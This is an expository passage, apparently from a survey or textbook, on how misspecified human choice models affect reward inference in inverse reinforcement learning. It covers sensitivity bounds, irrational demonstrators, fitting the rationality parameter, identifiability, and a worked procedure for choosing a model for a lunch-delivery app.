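Better algorithms often cut computation greatly, by a factor of about 3,500 in one cooking task for a person and a robot. They did not bring a comparable improvement in identifiability, which was a problem in four of the cases and for some models of similar options. Each time, researchers had to collect a different kind of data or assume part of the answer.

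### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

Whether a more realistic model is worth the extra effort depends on how much damage a wrong model does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures a model's error by the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. It proves that when actions vary continuously, even a tiny divergence can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any dataset, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person whose most likely actions are exactly the observed ones and whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong.

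In a version of their example, a woman picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers if her reward parameter is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. If she picks 0.9, a softmax learner infers that the parameter is near 1. But people with a parameter below 0.001 might have an unusual preference for 0.9, which makes them a billion times as likely as softmax predicts to pick a number within a tiny interval around it. If the interval is $10^{-12}$ wide, they still pick a number in it less than once in a thousand choices, so softmax describes their choices almost perfectly. Yet a learner whose model included this preference would infer that her parameter is below 0.001.

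Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide with the very actions in the data. They also prove a more encouraging result under two conditions. The first is that the data would single out one reward if the learner had the right model. The second is that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards everywhere as a function of the reward parameters, by at least some amount $c$, for both the person and the model. If $\theta^*$ is the reward inferred with the right model and $\tilde\theta$ the one inferred with the wrong model, then

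$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\big]$$

The average on the right covers the states that the person visits, so errors about situations that never arise don't count.

Suppose the reward for tea is 1 higher than for coffee, and the learner assumes a rationality parameter of 1 when the true value is 0.85. The person picks tea 70% of the time and the model predicts 73%, a divergence of 0.0023. If the reward gap could be anything from −2 to 2, then $c$ is about 0.094 and the theorem limits the typical error to 0.22. With plenty of data the learner infers a gap of 0.85, so the actual error is 0.15. When people have strong preferences, their choices hardly change with the reward, so if gaps of up to 5 are possible, $c$ is much smaller and the limit rises to 0.83.

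Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the second condition, even though the condition seems natural. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't turn her towards vanilla. Their formulas for particular biases can also be very loose. If a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the true one is 0.9, with four actions and rewards of at most 1, the formula shows only that the divergence is at most 720, which is too high a limit to be useful.

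### Testing the bound

Hong and colleagues then tested how large an error ordinary biases cause. In three grid worlds, simulated people could settle for a nearby square worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth more. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some people underestimated this risk and others discounted the future too heavily, but the learner assumed they had neither bias. Its error about the goal's value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between its model of people and their actual behavior. The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot steers a spacecraft onto a pad, where the learner had to infer the pad's location.

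Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings, then gave the learner a series of models that blended near-optimal play with this network. The error in the inferred position shrank as the blend came closer to the network.

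This evidence is encouraging but limited. The learner had only one number to infer, and the "person" was a network that imitated ten people at once. Each improved model also moved straight towards the truth, whereas a designer who adds one realistic feature may fix one mistake and expose another. In Milli and Dragan's example with three signals, one model predicted people better but inferred their wants worse. The theorem allows this because a better model lowers the limit on the error, but not necessarily the error itself.

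Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that data rarely identify a single reward and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often the curvature condition holds. They also reject squared distance as a measure of error, because doubling every reward produces a large distance without changing any decision, while two very close rewards can lead to opposite actions. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors by this measure.

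A small example shows why the two groups disagree. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee by 0.04. Softmax predicts that she picks tea 51% of the time, but a slight habit lowers this to 49%, so the learner infers that she prefers coffee by 0.04. The squared error is only 0.0064, but the ranking is reversed, so the error on Skalse and Abate's measure is 1, the maximum. If the gap is 0.04, coffee is almost as good for her as tea. But she would make the same choices if the gap were 4 and her rationality parameter were 0.01, and then serving her coffee would be a serious mistake.

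### Errors that a decision can tolerate

How accurate an inferred reward has to be depends on how it will be used. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two standards. The weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

The second standard is stricter than it sounds. Suppose coffee is worth 3, tea 2 and juice 0. A machine that always serves tea earns 2, while one that serves coffee or juice at random earns 1.5 on average. If a learner infers that tea is worth 1, it has the three drinks in the right order but ranks the two machines wrongly. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment only if they differ by some combination of three changes:

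- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding a bonus for entering a state that leaving it takes back, as in the example of the manager who seemed to enjoy replacing engines
- shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average

A further result shows which errors in the choice model are harmless. Suppose a model recovers a good enough reward when it is right. It also does so for people who don't follow it, provided that each of them behaves as the model would predict if her reward were changed in a harmless way. If the data are never impossible under the model, these are the only harmless errors.

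A wrong rationality parameter is a good example. If a person's parameter is 0.5 and the learner assumes it is 1, the learner infers rewards half as large as her real ones. This changes no ranking, so the error is harmless. But suppose her parameter is 1 for main courses and 0.25 for desserts, and her favourite in each is better than the alternative by 2. The learner infers the right gap for main courses but a gap of only 0.5 for desserts. It can still order her favourite of each. But if the main course mattered slightly less to her than the dessert, and the restaurant could provide only one of her favourites, the learner would wrongly give up the dessert.

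### When irrational people reveal more

A biased person isn't necessarily harder to learn from than a rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random errors, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They modeled each kind by changing the equation that a perfect planner would solve. The learner knew exactly how each person decided, and it computed the probability of each of 64 possible rewards from up to 30 observed actions.

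With enough data, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting that allowed better inference than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. A certain degree of optimism was the most informative.

The reason is that a rational person may do the same thing whatever she wants. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars regardless of how much she cared about speed. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, and otherwise merged. The table shows how much probability the learner typically gave to the right reward, out of four:

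| Steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability of the right reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

With seven steps, the learner did no better than guessing. Chan and colleagues prove that random errors can have the same advantage, because the rate of mistakes shows how much better one option is than the other.

The learner benefits from the bias only if it models the bias. When it assumed softmax, with the rationality parameter fixed at 10, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because she couldn't see a better one further away. The learner concluded that the distant reward wasn't much better.

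An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually gave better results than softmax, and so did one that represented short-sightedness as discounting when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead. However, all these people were simulated, and each had only one bias. Chan and colleagues also fixed softmax's rationality parameter at a high value, so some of the damage may have come from overconfidence.

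### Fitting the rationality parameter

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much a designer can gain by keeping softmax and fitting only this one parameter. Ordinary choices reveal only the product of the parameter and the reward gap, so the researchers added a calibration stage. They told each simulated person what the rewards were, collected 20 pieces of feedback, and chose the parameter that made this feedback most likely. The learner then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

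When people made many random errors, the fitted parameter gave much better results than the common default of 1, and nearly the same results as the true value. Guessing too high did far more harm than guessing too low. Suppose tea is better by 2 and the person's rationality parameter is 0.5, so she picks tea 73% of the time. The learner starts out undecided between "tea is better by 2" and "coffee is better by 2", and sees one choice:

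| Parameter the learner assumes | Probability it gives to whichever drink she chose |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 5 | 99.995% |

Her choice is a mistake 27% of the time. After a mistake, the low setting leaves the learner uncertain enough for later choices to correct it easily, while the high setting makes it almost certain of a false conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed parameter rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward has the highest likelihood at any setting, although other rewards may tie with it.

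Fitting the parameter also helped with some biases that softmax doesn't describe. It reduced the losses when the learner learned from short-sighted people or from people who cared only about the most intense moments, but not when it learned from optimists. Even where fitting helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the bias. In the worst settings, every candidate reward fitted the biased behaviour about equally well, so the learner could not have identified the right one with any value of the parameter.

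A study with seven people gave similar results. They guided a figure around a grid with slippery controls, and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting the parameter improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations, but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample is small, and the method requires people to pursue a reward that someone else has given them, which may be harder in everyday tasks than on a grid. Still, the method adds only one parameter, so it makes sense to try it before a more elaborate model.

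### Three sources of error

An inferred reward can contain three kinds of error. Misspecification error would remain even with unlimited data and perfect computation. Estimation error comes from a limited sample. Computational error arises when a search stops early, a simulation uses too few draws, or an approximate planner replaces an exact one.

Suppose a simple model has a misspecification error of 0.04 and an estimation error of $1/n$ after $n$ observations. A richer model has no misspecification error, but it has ten times as many parameters and an estimation error of $10/n$. In the last column, an imperfect search adds 0.02 to the richer model's error:

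| Observations | Simple model | Richer model | Richer model, imperfect search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 225 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.064 |
| 450 | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

The simple model is better up to 225 observations, or up to 450 if the search is imperfect. If the search adds 0.04 or more, the simple model is better with any number of observations. Shah and colleagues' trainable planner had this kind of problem, sometimes doing worse than an exact planner that ignored people's biases.

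Lack of identifiability adds a further error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who acts in several environments and follows a softmax planner with a known rationality parameter. It bounds the loss from using the inferred reward in a new environment by the sum of two terms. The first falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second stays the same as demonstrations are added, because it comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the old ones. If the person doesn't follow the assumed planner exactly, the bound gains a third term, which grows with how far she falls short of it.

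Villin and colleagues reduce the first term by letting the learner choose the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of. In a test with 100 random mazes, one version of the method did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. The method often chose mazes with no route to any goal. A person who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that she is indifferent between the other squares. When the environments were all equivalent, choosing between them brought no benefit.

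### A procedure for choosing a model

Consider a delivery app that suggests lunches and learns from what customers order. Its designer could choose a model in six steps:

1. State the decision that the reward will serve. If the app only puts one dish at the top of the screen, it needs to know each customer's favourite. If it also decides whether a better lunch is worth a longer wait, it needs to know how much better the lunch is.
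2. Start with the cheapest model that could support this decision. This will often be softmax with a fitted rationality parameter. A designer who can't fit the parameter should guess low.
3. Look for systematic misfit. Random errors leave no pattern, so it helps to check the predictions separately for different customers, menus and delivery times. The designer should also check which dishes customers saw, since someone who never scrolls down hasn't rejected the dishes at the bottom. Suppose the app underpredicts orders of burgers when delivery is fast.
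4. Add the one feature that would change the decision. Perhaps customers give in to temptation when a burger could arrive within minutes, in which case the app may be promoting lunches they regret. Giving each customer a separate rationality parameter might also improve the predictions, but it wouldn't change anyone's favourite dish.
5. Check identifiability before paying for more computation. The designer can do this by looking for two explanations that fit equally well and recommend different actions.
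6. Test the learner on simulated customers with known rewards, including some who don't follow the model. Then test it on a situation that differs from the training data, such as a new menu, because a random sample of old orders can't show whether the reward still works when circumstances change.

The fifth step can prevent a lot of wasted effort. Suppose customers choose burgers over salads 60% of the time when delivery is fast. They may like fresh burgers more than salads, by 0.41, or they may prefer salad by 1 but feel a temptation that adds 1.41 to the burger's appeal. Both explanations fit the 60% figure equally well. If customers order a day ahead, with equally fast delivery from the kitchen, the first explanation predicts 60% burgers and the second 27%. Twenty such orders would typically favour the right explanation by about 100 to one.

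### Asking an easier question

Changing the feedback may be easier than changing the model. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, analyses people who know that they will face temptation. The app could ask a customer whether she wants tomorrow's menu to have only salads or both salads and burgers. Someone who feels no temptation doesn't need the salad-only menu, because she can ignore the burgers. A customer who asks for the salad-only menu reveals that burgers tempt her and that she would rather not give in.

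Milli proves that a learner that ignores temptation can't recover what a tempted person wanted beforehand. This can be learned from the person's comparisons of menus, and the number of comparisons needed grows as $n^2 \log n$ for $n$ dishes, or as $n \log n$ for an approximate answer. With 20 dishes, that is about 1,700 comparisons, or 90 for an approximate answer, leaving out constants, even though there are over a million possible menus. The method works only for sophisticated customers, who foresee their own lapses.

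Clear signals can also help a learner interpret unclear ones. On Twitter, people like, share and click on posts for many reasons, and nobody has a good model of all of them. Milli assumed only that people mean it when they tell the site not to show them something. This assumption let the learner estimate how the other behaviours relate to what users value. Milli checked the results qualitatively, which provides weaker evidence than a test against known preferences would.

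The best kind of question also depends on how reliably people can answer it. In one of Milli's experiments, demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons were most useful later, for fine-tuning. But Ghosal and colleagues found that when people make many errors, comparisons are more informative from the start, even if people are equally unreliable at both. A careless person giving a demonstration can do anything and will often do something uninformative, while a comparison can leave such options out.

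A learner that chooses its own questions therefore needs a good estimate of the rationality parameter for each kind of feedback. In one simulation, people were much better at comparisons than at demonstrations, and a learner that assumed the default of 1 for both chose its questions badly. A low guess did harm here too, because the learner underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues didn't count the time and effort that each question takes. If a demonstration takes two minutes and a comparison takes ten seconds, a comparison is the better choice if it provides more than a twelfth of the information.
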